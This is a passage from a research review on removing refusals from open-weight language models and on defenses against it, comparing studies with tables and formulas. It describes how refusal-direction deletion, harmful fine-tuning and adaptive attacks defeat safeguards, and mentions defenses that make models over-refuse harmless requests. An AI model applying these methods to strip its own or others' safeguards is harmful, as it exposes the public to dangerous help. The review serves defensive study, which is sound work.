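In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested how much this order matters. They applied each of six defenses to four open-weight models, then kept fine-tuning on the same harmful data for three full passes, at three learning rates. The attack did not use any knowledge of how the defenses worked. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, with an average increase of 0.372 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored 0.515–0.527 and the undefended model scored 0.528.

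A developer can also train for longer, but only until release, whereas the attacker sets the training budget afterwards. Even with this advantage, attackers didn't always get a model that was both harmful and capable. One defense kept the harmfulness of Zephyr 7B below 0.07 throughout, although it had already lowered the model's capability score from 66% to 43%. With the same defense, Qwen3 8B became more harmful under attack, but its capability score fell from 46% to 26%. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and acknowledge that a longer attack might have given different results.

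In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had extra defenses. For each pair of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered a general knowledge score by no more than 10%. Every model had at least one attack that raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale. Picking the best of many trials inflates the result somewhat, since part of the best score is luck, but an attacker can also retry and needs only one success.

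An attacker who knows the defense can do still better. Lee, Lee and colleagues found that removing the two largest directions from a fine-tuning update brought refusals back to 76–100% in four models after short fine-tuning runs. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to withstand this method, the repair restored no refusals. Simply training the model for longer also weakened the repair, which then recovered only about a third of the model's original refusals.

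The order reverses when a company runs the fine-tuning for its customers, because it can respond after they submit their data. The attacker's advantage therefore comes from having the weights rather than from the mathematics.

Protection also has to hold through every step of fine-tuning, even without an attacker, whereas someone can delete a direction in one calculation. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates which start at right angles to safety-related directions don't stay that way, because the slope of the task's error changes as the weights move. This curvature can steer later steps back toward those directions. By the paper's analysis, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply that loss by 16.

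The paper extends this criticism to null-space projections, but the criticism seems too strong for an exact projection of every trained matrix, which keeps the outputs on the stored prompts fixed at every step. The criticism applies better to constraints calculated once from the first gradients, such as the version of OGPSA that stopped protecting factual recall when its gradients became outdated. It also applies to harmful prompts that K does not cover.

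### Recomputing a direction from the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the activations needed to estimate its refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues did this for published models, and so did Young. A developer therefore can't make removal much harder by keeping the direction secret.

An estimated direction does not always control refusal, however. When Young edited Gemma 4 31B using the simple difference in means, the model refused more than before. Secrecy is weak protection, but a model can be trained so that the usual calculation gives a misleading estimate. Young cites one defense that plants decoy directions and cut the success rate of an attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Such defenses may become less useful as removal methods stop relying on an estimated direction.

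Defenders benefit from the same fact. A user can apply the SDA repair, for example, without waiting for the developer to publish a direction.

### Is suppressing refusals easier than teaching them?

A developer wants the model to refuse harmful requests of every kind, whatever their wording, and to answer everything else. Someone who removes refusals wants the model to answer both harmful and harmless requests, so the edited model no longer needs to tell them apart.

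Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, tested more generally whether it is easier to train a model back toward its earlier behavior than forward to later behavior. They fine-tuned base models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers generated by later ones, and later copies on answers generated by earlier ones. The later copies reached a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. On the safety dataset, though, the differences were only 0.0007 to 0.0432, with errors of about 0.2 to 0.3. The two directions also used different answers, so the lower error may mean only that the earlier copies' answers were more predictable.

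In a second, more direct experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost that safety faster. In a further test on Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger models initially lost safety faster.

Ji and colleagues derive that new data disturbs what a model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Safety training uses far less text than the first round of training, so its effects are disturbed more. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and they have not tested it across a full training process. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026)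 builds on this account and argues that the fine-tuning examples most likely to pull a model back toward its behavior before safety training are those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would predict.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that models that had lost their refusals were easy to repair, which suggests that removing refusals is not always easier than adding them. They fine-tuned three safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each one on a single harmful request with a refusal, which an algorithm had selected from 256 candidates. The table shows the attack success rate at each stage.

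| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Zhang, He and colleagues found that the gradient of the safety example lies mostly in a few directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful fine-tuning. That would explain why the repair needed so little training. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, which they had fine-tuned to write database queries, the repair left scores for general knowledge and conversation almost unchanged. These scores don't measure whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

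All of these models had learned to refuse before the harmful fine-tuning, so the single example probably reactivated refusal behavior they still contained. The results therefore support the narrower claim that teaching a model to refuse for the first time takes many examples, but restoring refusals it has already learned can be as quick as suppressing them.

The asymmetry may also depend on when a model learns a behavior. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) argues that safety training after the first round only redirects or suppresses harmful capabilities, while anything a model absorbs early is much harder to remove. If so, teaching safety behavior early could make it more durable too. Young cites a comparison of several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The version with the full set of safety measures in its first round of training resisted refusal removal best. This evidence comes from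 one small model, but it suggests that refusals are easy to suppress partly because developers usually teach them late.

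## Are safety and capability really separate inside a model?

People who delete a refusal direction hope that the model uses it only for refusal. Safe LoRA relies on a similar assumption, that the directions it keeps hold little besides safety. If safety shares its directions with ordinary abilities, protecting it will interfere with new learning, and removing it will have side effects. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues searched five models for a subspace specific to safety and found none (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025). Tests of edited models have also found side effects, including on a task that the models never refuse.

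### Projecting useful and harmful updates

Ponkshe and colleagues studied Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's, as Safe LoRA does. They applied singular value decomposition to the difference and stored the k output directions with the largest singular values as the columns of a matrix U. They call the span of these columns the alignment subspace, and P = UUᵀ projects onto it.

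They then fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 math problems or on 4,000 unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. They kept only PΔ, the part of each resulting update Δ that lies inside the alignment subspace, and added it back to the chat model. As a control, they did the same with random directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should matter more for the harmful update than for the math update.

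The first comparison was of size. The share of an update that falls inside the subspace is

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This share grew in proportion to k and was about the same for both kinds of update, and for alignment directions and random ones. Neither update was concentrated in the alignment subspace.

The effect on behavior did depend on which directions Ponkshe and colleagues kept. The table shows the results when they kept a quarter of the available directions. Accuracy is the GSM8K score after training on math. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to harmful requests after training on unsafe data.

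| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Random quarter | Alignment quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy | 47% | 50% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy | 13% | 17% | 21% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, accuracy | 20% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

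In the small Qwen model, the alignment quarter produced 43% of the full gain in accuracy and 46% of the full increase in harmfulness. The random quarter produced 21% and 19%. The alignment directions therefore made both kinds of training more effective, to about the same degree. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is broadly sensitive to these directions.

Llama 2 7B fits this account less well. Its alignment quarter produced 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for the random quarter, but its advantage in accuracy was only one point. The model's alignment subspace may contain somewhat more about safety than about mathematics.

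Chat training changes much more than safety, so the team also built a subspace from base models fine-tuned only on safe answers. The results were similar, but this is a weaker test because the fine-tuning made the models only a little safer. Llama 2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness afterwards, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version. The pattern also held when the team trained the smallest Llama model for safety with preference optimization.

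### Filtering harm out of a mixed update

Ponkshe and colleagues also tested whether projection can remove only the harmful part of an update. They mixed 20% unsafe answers into the math data, fine-tuned on the mixture, and deleted the part of the update inside the alignment subspace, leaving Δ − PΔ.

Deleting more directions lowered both harmfulness and accuracy. Deleting alignment directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as deleting random ones, but lowered accuracy more. In the smaller Qwen models, general-knowledge scores changed by no more than about a point, so the projection had not damaged the models overall. These models also refused only 3–6% of harmless requests, so they had not become safer by refusing everything.

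### Comparing updates and activations

The alignment subspace might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the largest directions of the different updates with one another. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are k₁ and k₂ directions at right angles within each set, the overlap of the two subspaces is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so a shared safety subspace should give them a large overlap. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but this pair never had the largest overlap in any layer of any model. The math update and the harmful update often had more in common.

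Activations gave a similar result. The team ran 5,000 math problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and compared the subspaces that the activations mostly occupied. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for the math problems.

These comparisons rank directions by size, so they could miss a small direction with a large effect. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that the refusal directions of OLMo 3 7B and gpt-oss-20b lie where activations vary least. The largest directions of an activation mostly reflect its topic and wording, so two sets of harmful prompts could differ a lot in those directions and still share a refusal signal. The results from Ponkshe and colleagues are good evidence that the dominant directions are not specific to safety, but much weaker evidence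 that no safety-specific direction exists.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a refusal direction can control one fixed model at particular layers. They distinguish this from finding a stable subspace that contains only safety and survives further training. They tested only linear subspaces, so safety could still be separate from capability in some nonlinear way.

### Shared neurons and attention heads

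Safety and other abilities also overlap in individual parts of a model. One method that Li and colleagues tested looks for safety neurons, where a neuron is a row or column of a weight matrix. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons it selected from ten sets of harmful requests overlapped by 62%. When they excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests, the overlap fell to 16%. The neurons that the method found most consistently were therefore largely ones that also mattered for ordinary requests.

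In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap between refusal and truthfulness. They trained a rank-1 LoRA update on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, which gave them a direction for false statements, and steered Llama 3 8B away from it. At the highest strength, the TruthfulQA score rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. At a lower strength, the TruthfulQA score rose by about one point and the attack success rate rose to 2.2%.

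To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads, the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention, one at a time. Some heads contributed both to false answers and to refusals, and disabling 20 of these shared heads made the model much easier to attack. Within the heads, however, the researchers could use sparse autoencoders to distinguish refusal features from those related to truthfulness. Fine-tuning that left the refusal features unchanged kept the model safe without reducing task performance. Whether refusal and truthfulness look separate therefore depends on whether one examines whole heads or the features within them.

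The relationship between refusal and truthfulness is more complicated than a single shared direction. Arditi and colleagues found that deleting the refusal direction lowers TruthfulQA scores. Yet steering a model toward truthfulness weakens its refusals. If both behaviors rose and fell together along one direction, that steering would have strengthened refusals.

### Side effects on decisions that involve no refusal

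*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether removing refusal changes a model's judgment on a task it never refuses. Once a week for 18 weeks, the models predicted whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. For each prediction, they read a fixed set of analyst reports and a debate between optimistic and pessimistic experts. They also stated their confidence and wrote one sentence arguing against the prediction.

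Fafuła used a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, a Qwen model with 30 billion, and a version of each edited to remove its refusal direction. Five runs per case gave 5,400 decisions per model, or 21,600 in total. Short-term share prices are nearly unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models should reflect their inclinations more than their skill. The table shows how the edited models differed from the originals.

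| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

The increase in optimism is the strongest result because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. The 95% confidence intervals were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The other effects came from exploratory analysis, and Fafuła finalized the list of uncertainty words only after the run. Another prediction, that the edited models would give fewer answers with very low confidence, failed because almost no model gave such answers.

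Both versions of each model received the same reports, so the market's rise during most of the 18 weeks can't explain the gap. In weeks when the market fell, the edited Gemma model predicted a rise 9.0 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 10.3 points more often. The extra optimism did not add skill, and none of the four models did better than holding the shares.

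General damage is also an unlikely explanation, because every answer was in the required format and the two Qwen models followed the detailed instructions equally well. However, when asked what would change its answer, the edited Gemma model named a concrete price or level in 85% of cases instead of 95%.

Even so, the experiment can't show that the loss of refusal itself caused the changes. It had no control model with a random direction deleted, so any edit of similar size might have had some of the same effects. It also covered only one task, in Polish. The edited models all came from a single publisher, whose procedure is not fully public.

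### How one edit can have opposite effects

The original models never refused a prediction, so Fafuła argues that the edit can't have released opinions that refusals were holding back. But a model's activations can have a component along the refusal direction even when it answers normally, and deletion removes that too. Suppose a later layer computes the model's confidence as cᵀx, where x is the activation and c is a fixed vector. Deleting the refusal direction r then changes the confidence by

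−(cᵀr)(rᵀx)

The change in confidence is zero only if c is at right angles to r or if x has no component along r. Its sign depends on the model. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), as in the earlier example, rᵀx = 3, so confidence falls by 1.8 if c = (1, 0) and rises by 2.4 if c = (0, −1). The same edit could therefore make Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. Fafuła suggests measuring the relevant directions in both models but has not done so.

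### Capability loss in a widely used edited model

Downloaded edited models are usually made by strangers, perhaps with less care than a research team would take. *What does abliteration actually cost* reports tests of one such model, with 27 billion parameters and about 216,000 downloads. It scored 83.8% on MMLU and the original scored 84.4%, a difference small enough to be noise. Its TruthfulQA score was 5.75 or 6.87 points lower than the original's, depending on the scoring method, a larger loss than Arditi and colleagues had found in the largest model of each family. In a follow-up, *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, most of the TruthfulQA loss remained after a more careful edit.

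Deleting the refusal direction may also impair reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the deletion generally lowered four reasoning models' scores on difficult but harmless math and science problems.

A model can also keep its knowledge but use it less reliably. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* reports that one model made false statements in 30.6% of its answers to TruthfulQA questions after editing, up from 18.6%. A linear classifier on the model's activations could still separate true statements from false ones almost as well as before. An edited Gemma model showed no increase in false statements. This evidence is weak because language models judged the answers, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing.

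### One control point in a shared computation

Other results suggest that refusal is separable. Deleting the refusal direction barely changes MMLU scores, and Wei and colleagues could stop refusals by removing about 3% of the weights. These findings are still compatible with entanglement if refusal is triggered at one point in the model but depends on information that the model also uses for other tasks.

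*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* provides some direct evidence on this question. In OLMo 3, whose developers published intermediate versions, the directions that represent moral content formed during the first round of training and survived safety training with one rotation. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model. A control added this late could be easy to remove without disturbing what the model learned earlier.

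How much deleting the refusal direction affects a model's other abilities depends on the information that refusal uses. In OLMo, the deletion ended refusals and lowered accuracy in judging moral scenarios only from 75% to 73%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%, while deleting random directions left it at about 75%. The random deletions are a control that Fafuła's experiment lacks, and they show that the side effect in Llama is specific to the refusal direction.

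To explain the difference, the study copied activations between pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgments. In OLMo, copying only the moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgment but 24% of the effect on refusal. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%. Refusal therefore seems to depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo, and to draw on much of the same moral information as judgment in Llama. The OLMo test used only 42 pairs, too few to be sure of the gap between 66% and 24%.

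The answer also depends on whether one looks at activations or weights. Many parts of a model can contribute to a single direction in the residual stream. In OLMo, the top ten attention heads supplied 45% of the attention heads' contribution to the refusal decision, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied more than a third of the total signal. Li and colleagues could therefore identify different weights from different sets of harmful requests, even if all those weights contributed to the same direction.

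Benchmarks can also make refusal look more separate from capability than it is. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), deleting the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter almost unchanged, but reduced signs of refusal when the model wrote its own answers to the questions it usually refused. A multiple-choice test can show that knowledge is intact, but it can't show whether a model has become more optimistic or hedges less, which are the changes Fafuła found.

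### Consequences for protection

Entanglement between safety and capability affects some protective methods more than others. GuardSpace doesn't require a separate safety subspace, because it fixes a layer's outputs on stored harmful prompts, whatever else the activations for those prompts encode. If safety and capability share directions, the model only has less room to learn the new task.

Safe LoRA relies more heavily on the separation of safety and capability. Ponkshe and colleagues found that a harmful update can do more damage inside the subspace Safe LoRA uses than along random directions, so confining an update to that subspace doesn't guarantee safety. Yet in tests by Djuhera and colleagues, Safe LoRA made Llama 2 7B much safer with little loss of accuracy. Safe LoRA corrects selected layers, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues projected either all layers or one at a time. Selecting layers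 may provide much of the benefit, in which case the method works for a different reason than its design suggests.

Entanglement might also explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Suppose safety depended on d directions in a space with one dimension for each of a model's n weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* shows that an update in a random direction would, on average, have only d/n of its squared length in those directions. For 1,000 directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million. Real fine-tuning often does far more damage than this suggests, so its updates can't be random with respect to safety.

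The directions that improve capability might overlap with safety directions from the start, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, or drift toward them during training. For the second case, one paper calculates that the distance moved along safety directions grows with the square of training time, and that the loss of safety grows with the square of that distance. The loss of safety therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, assuming the model begins with ideal safety behavior. A developer could detect an initial overlap from the first few updates, but would need to check repeatedly during training to catch a later drift.

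### Consequences for users of edited models

A person may remove refusals for a legitimate reason, such as to stop a model from declining ordinary questions about security or medicine, but the edit also changes the model's behavior on unrelated tasks. If the model advises on investments, a shift of 7 to 12 points toward optimism could matter more than the occasional refusal did. The user can't predict the change from results on another model, since confidence moved in opposite directions in Gemma and Qwen. To find out, the user has to give the original and edited models the same examples of the intended task and compare their answers.

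Even that comparison can mislead if the files differ in other ways. The edited Gemma model in Fafuła's study came with an outdated chat template (the file that formats messages for the model), which garbled the instructions. Fafuła noticed the problem only after comparing the exact text that the two versions received, then discarded the run and repeated all 5,400 decisions with the original template.

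## Can open-weight models be made to resist refusal removal?

Developers can make refusal removal less effective, but no published defense reliably stops an attacker who also fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. Researchers have tried training the model to refuse even after its refusal direction is removed, misleading the attacker's search for that direction, letting removal succeed but corrupting the model's answers, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

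### Rehearsing the deletion during training

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction r from the model's activations on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model therefore has to learn to refuse from x − r(rᵀx) as well as from the full activation x. ReFAT recomputes r from the model as its weights change, and also trains on ordinary requests so that the model doesn't start refusing everything.

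The earlier example described a model that adds up signals of violence, fraud and hate. Deleting the direction of the total stopped the model from refusing a request about fraud, even though the fraud signal was still the largest. ReFAT would train later layers to refuse based on that signal. According to Young, ReFAT cut the success rate of refusal removal in Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested extended refusal, which fine-tunes a model on long refusals that explain why the request is harmful. A short refusal such as "I can't help with that" concentrates the refusal signal in a few tokens, and the longer refusals are meant to spread it over many. Deleting the refusal direction then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models. However, the team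 tested only one kind of removal and did not compare the method with other defenses.

### Planting a decoy

An attacker usually estimates the refusal direction as a difference in means. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, try to corrupt this estimate. Their method, DDO, leaves most of the model alone and rewrites a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. Each rewritten neuron reads a, the component of its input along the refusal direction, and adds a vector to the residual stream along a decoy direction at right angles to refusal. The length of that vector is

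sβa²σ(βa)

where s and β are positive constants and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. With s = β = 1, the length is 8.6 when a = 3 but only 0.4 when a = −3. Harmful requests therefore receive a much larger push than harmless ones.

Suppose the average activation is (3, 0) on harmful requests and (0, 0) on harmless ones, so that refusal lies along the first axis. If the decoy adds 30 along the second axis on harmful requests, the difference in means becomes (3, 30), which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. If a later layer then writes a refusal signal of (3, 0), deleting the attacker's direction leaves (2.97, −0.30), so nearly all of the refusal signal remains.

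But the same deletion turns (3, 30), an activation that already contains the decoy, into (0, 0), which removes the refusal signal along with the decoy. A misleading direction alone therefore doesn't guarantee refusal. Muhamed and colleagues prove only that a strong decoy limits the overlap between the deleted directions and the refusal subspace. To keep the model refusing in practice, they also optimize the decoys against simulated deletions. Random decoys lowered the attack success rate in Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%, while optimized ones lowered it to 1.8%.

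The table compares DDO with three other defenses on that model. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations that precede harmful output, and RepBend reshapes activations through fine-tuning. The automated attack tries many edits and keeps the most successful. The adaptive attack is adjusted to the defense over several rounds. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered before any attack.

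| Defense | Standard deletion (%) | Automated attack (%) | Adaptive attack, worst round (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – | 94.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

The automated attack almost completely defeated ReFAT, and the adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against every defense. Testing only standard deletion would have made all four defenses look effective. Results also varied by model. Standard deletion succeeded against ReFAT 57.6% of the time in Mistral 7B and 52.9% in GLM-4 9B, while DDO kept the rate at or below 8% in all six model families tested.

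DDO's main advantage is speed. One optimization run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defenses, so a company that hosts models could apply it to ones it did not train. But the defender has to guess what kind of attack to expect, because a fixed amount of decoy signal can go into one strong decoy or several weaker ones. Using four groups of decoy neurons instead of one raised the success rate of single-direction deletion from 10% to 27% but lowered that of 16-direction deletion from 5% to 2%. DDO used more groups in the adaptive test than in the rest of the table.

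### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that training a model to survive one deletion leaves its harmful and harmless activations far apart, so an attacker can estimate another direction. Their method, developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase, tries to remove the difference that the attacker measures. Let p = rᵀx be the component of an activation along the estimated refusal direction. They define separability as

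d = (mean of p on harmful requests − mean of p on harmless requests)² / (variance of p on harmful requests + variance of p on harmless requests)

If the two means are 4 apart and each variance is 1, then d = 16/2 = 8. If the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the variances stay the same, d = 0.25/2 = 0.125, and the two groups largely overlap. Scaling down all the activations equally does not lower d. Halving them reduces the gap from 4 to 2 and each variance from 1 to 0.25, so d = 4/0.5, which is still 8.

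At each training step, INSEP selects the harmful and harmless requests that are easiest to tell apart, recalculates r, and adjusts a LoRA update to lower d. The model could lower d by losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but then it would have no basis for refusing. Other terms in the training objective therefore reward the model for repeating its original refusals and answers to ordinary requests.

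Before INSEP, a random harmful request to Llama 3.2 1B had a larger component along the refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After INSEP, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. A different linear classifier still separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the model had kept information about harm. But deleting that classifier's direction did not make the model comply, and neither direction controlled its refusals.

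The overlap seems to provide much of the protection. When Brugere and colleagues removed the separability term from the training objective for Qwen 2.5 7B, the harm score after standard deletion rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Refusing, evading and answering badly

A low harm score doesn't prove that a defense preserved refusal. The model may also have dodged the question or written nonsense. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine several measures in one score:

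(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU score retained

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests the model declines. The formula uses the worst of these three, so a good result on one can't offset a bad result on another. The last factor can't exceed 1.

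In Qwen 2.5 7B, AMRA, a defense that disguises the refusal signal, had an average harm score of 0.06, slightly better than INSEP's 0.08. But only 53% of AMRA's answers were direct, compared with 94% of INSEP's, and the model kept 85% of its MMLU score with AMRA and all of it with INSEP. The combined score, which multiplies these two rates by one minus the harm score, was 0.42 for AMRA and 0.86 for INSEP.

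The full test covered seven defenses, five attacks and eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth supplies the opening words of the model's answer. ART, like ReFAT, simulates deletion during training. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations, and Booster is designed to protect against harmful fine-tuning. The table gives averages over all eight models, except for AMRA, whose averages cover seven.

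| Defense | Harm after attack | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| AMRA | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| LAT | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 |

AMRA ranked second on harm but had the lowest combined score. LAT's harm score in Llama 3.2 1B was 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. ReFAT had a lower combined score than no defense in five of the eight models, although it had succeeded under standard deletion when Muhamed and colleagues tested an already public version in Llama 3 8B. Brugere and colleagues instead retrained ReFAT for each model with its published default settings, which may not have suited every model.

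INSEP's lead warrants some caution because its designers also chose the tests and the scoring method. However, they tuned several rival methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, and the best reached 0.763. INSEP scored 0.776 on the same model even when they counted only the most damaging attack. They also tried a broader search for the refusal direction on Llama 3.2 1B. The worst harm score was 0.33 with INSEP and 0.80 without a defense. Training INSEP against the broader search lowered its worst harm score to 0.13.

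Fine-tuning removed the advantage. After 100 steps of training on harmful data, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.72 for harm with INSEP and 0.73 with no defense, and none of the other defenses scored below 0.71. Brugere and colleagues left this attack out of their main comparison because it did not distinguish the defenses. The results therefore show resistance only to refusal removal by direct editing.

### Defenses that faced only one kind of attack

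Other developers prepared only for fine-tuning. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and trains the model to refuse afterwards. SEAM trains the model so that learning harmful answers also damages its general abilities. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether these safeguards also protect against attacks that involve no training.

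Refusal removal raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM from 0–2% to 73–96% on three benchmarks. Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 96 edits produced a harmful answer, which favors the attacker. But a single edit chosen in advance still succeeded 58% of the time on one benchmark, 84% on another, and only 8% on the third.

TAR was more resistant, with a rise from 5% to 26% on the BeaverTails benchmark. Elsewhere, the paper is inconsistent about TAR, reporting the same attack's success rate on HarmBench as both 33% and 77%. Some of TAR's resistance may also come from general damage to the model, which would leave it less able to give harmful help. The model's MMLU score was 47.4 with TAR and 68.0 without it.

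Kuo and colleagues introduced ART to address this gap. Combining it with TAR made the model more robust than TAR alone. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 43.0% of the time, down from 76.6% on the original model, and refusal removal still succeeded 67% of the time, down from 99%. ART can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. The share refused by a small Gemma model rose from 0% to 11%.

Claims of robustness become outdated quickly, partly because the original tests are so narrow. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier defenses against refusal removal and found none that its designers had tested against more than one removal method. A new attack can then overturn the result without any change to the model, and attackers can wait to see a defense before they respond. Even the large INSEP comparison was soon incomplete, because DDO appeared in September 2026, after the team had run its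 experiments. The two defenses have therefore not been compared in the same test.

### Making the recovered answers false

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that attackers will remove refusals. Its defense, developed at Microsoft, trains the model to give wrong answers to hazardous requests once refusals are removed. Each wrong answer looks genuine but contains an error that makes the procedure fail. This is meant to make the edited model untrustworthy, because users can't tell which answers are false without checking them.

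The method trains one set of weights to behave differently before and after the deletion of the refusal direction. Its first stage minimizes the sum of three terms:

−log p_attacked(false answer) − log p_released(refusal) + 2D

Here p_attacked is the probability the model assigns to the false answer while training code simulates the deletion, and p_released is the probability it assigns to a refusal without the deletion. D measures how much the released model's responses to ordinary requests differ from the original model's. In a second stage, the attacked model writes several answers, another language model judges them, and preference optimization makes the flawed answers more likely than the usable ones.

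An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that simulating the deletion during training creates the split. Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce the phrase in response to certain prompts. When training simulated the deletion, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses before a real deletion and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of responses before deletion and 0.14% after.

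Russinovich tested the full defense on chemical and biological hazards in eight models, seven of which met the targets set in advance. In those seven, 51–90% of the answers after refusal removal contained an error serious enough to make the procedure fail. The table shows four of the seven models. The last column gives the share of each model's 24 requests for which an attacker could combine 64 answers into a fully usable procedure.

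| Model | Flawed answers without the defense | Flawed answers with the defense | Usable procedure from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 90% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | no valid result |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13% | 51% | 62.5% |

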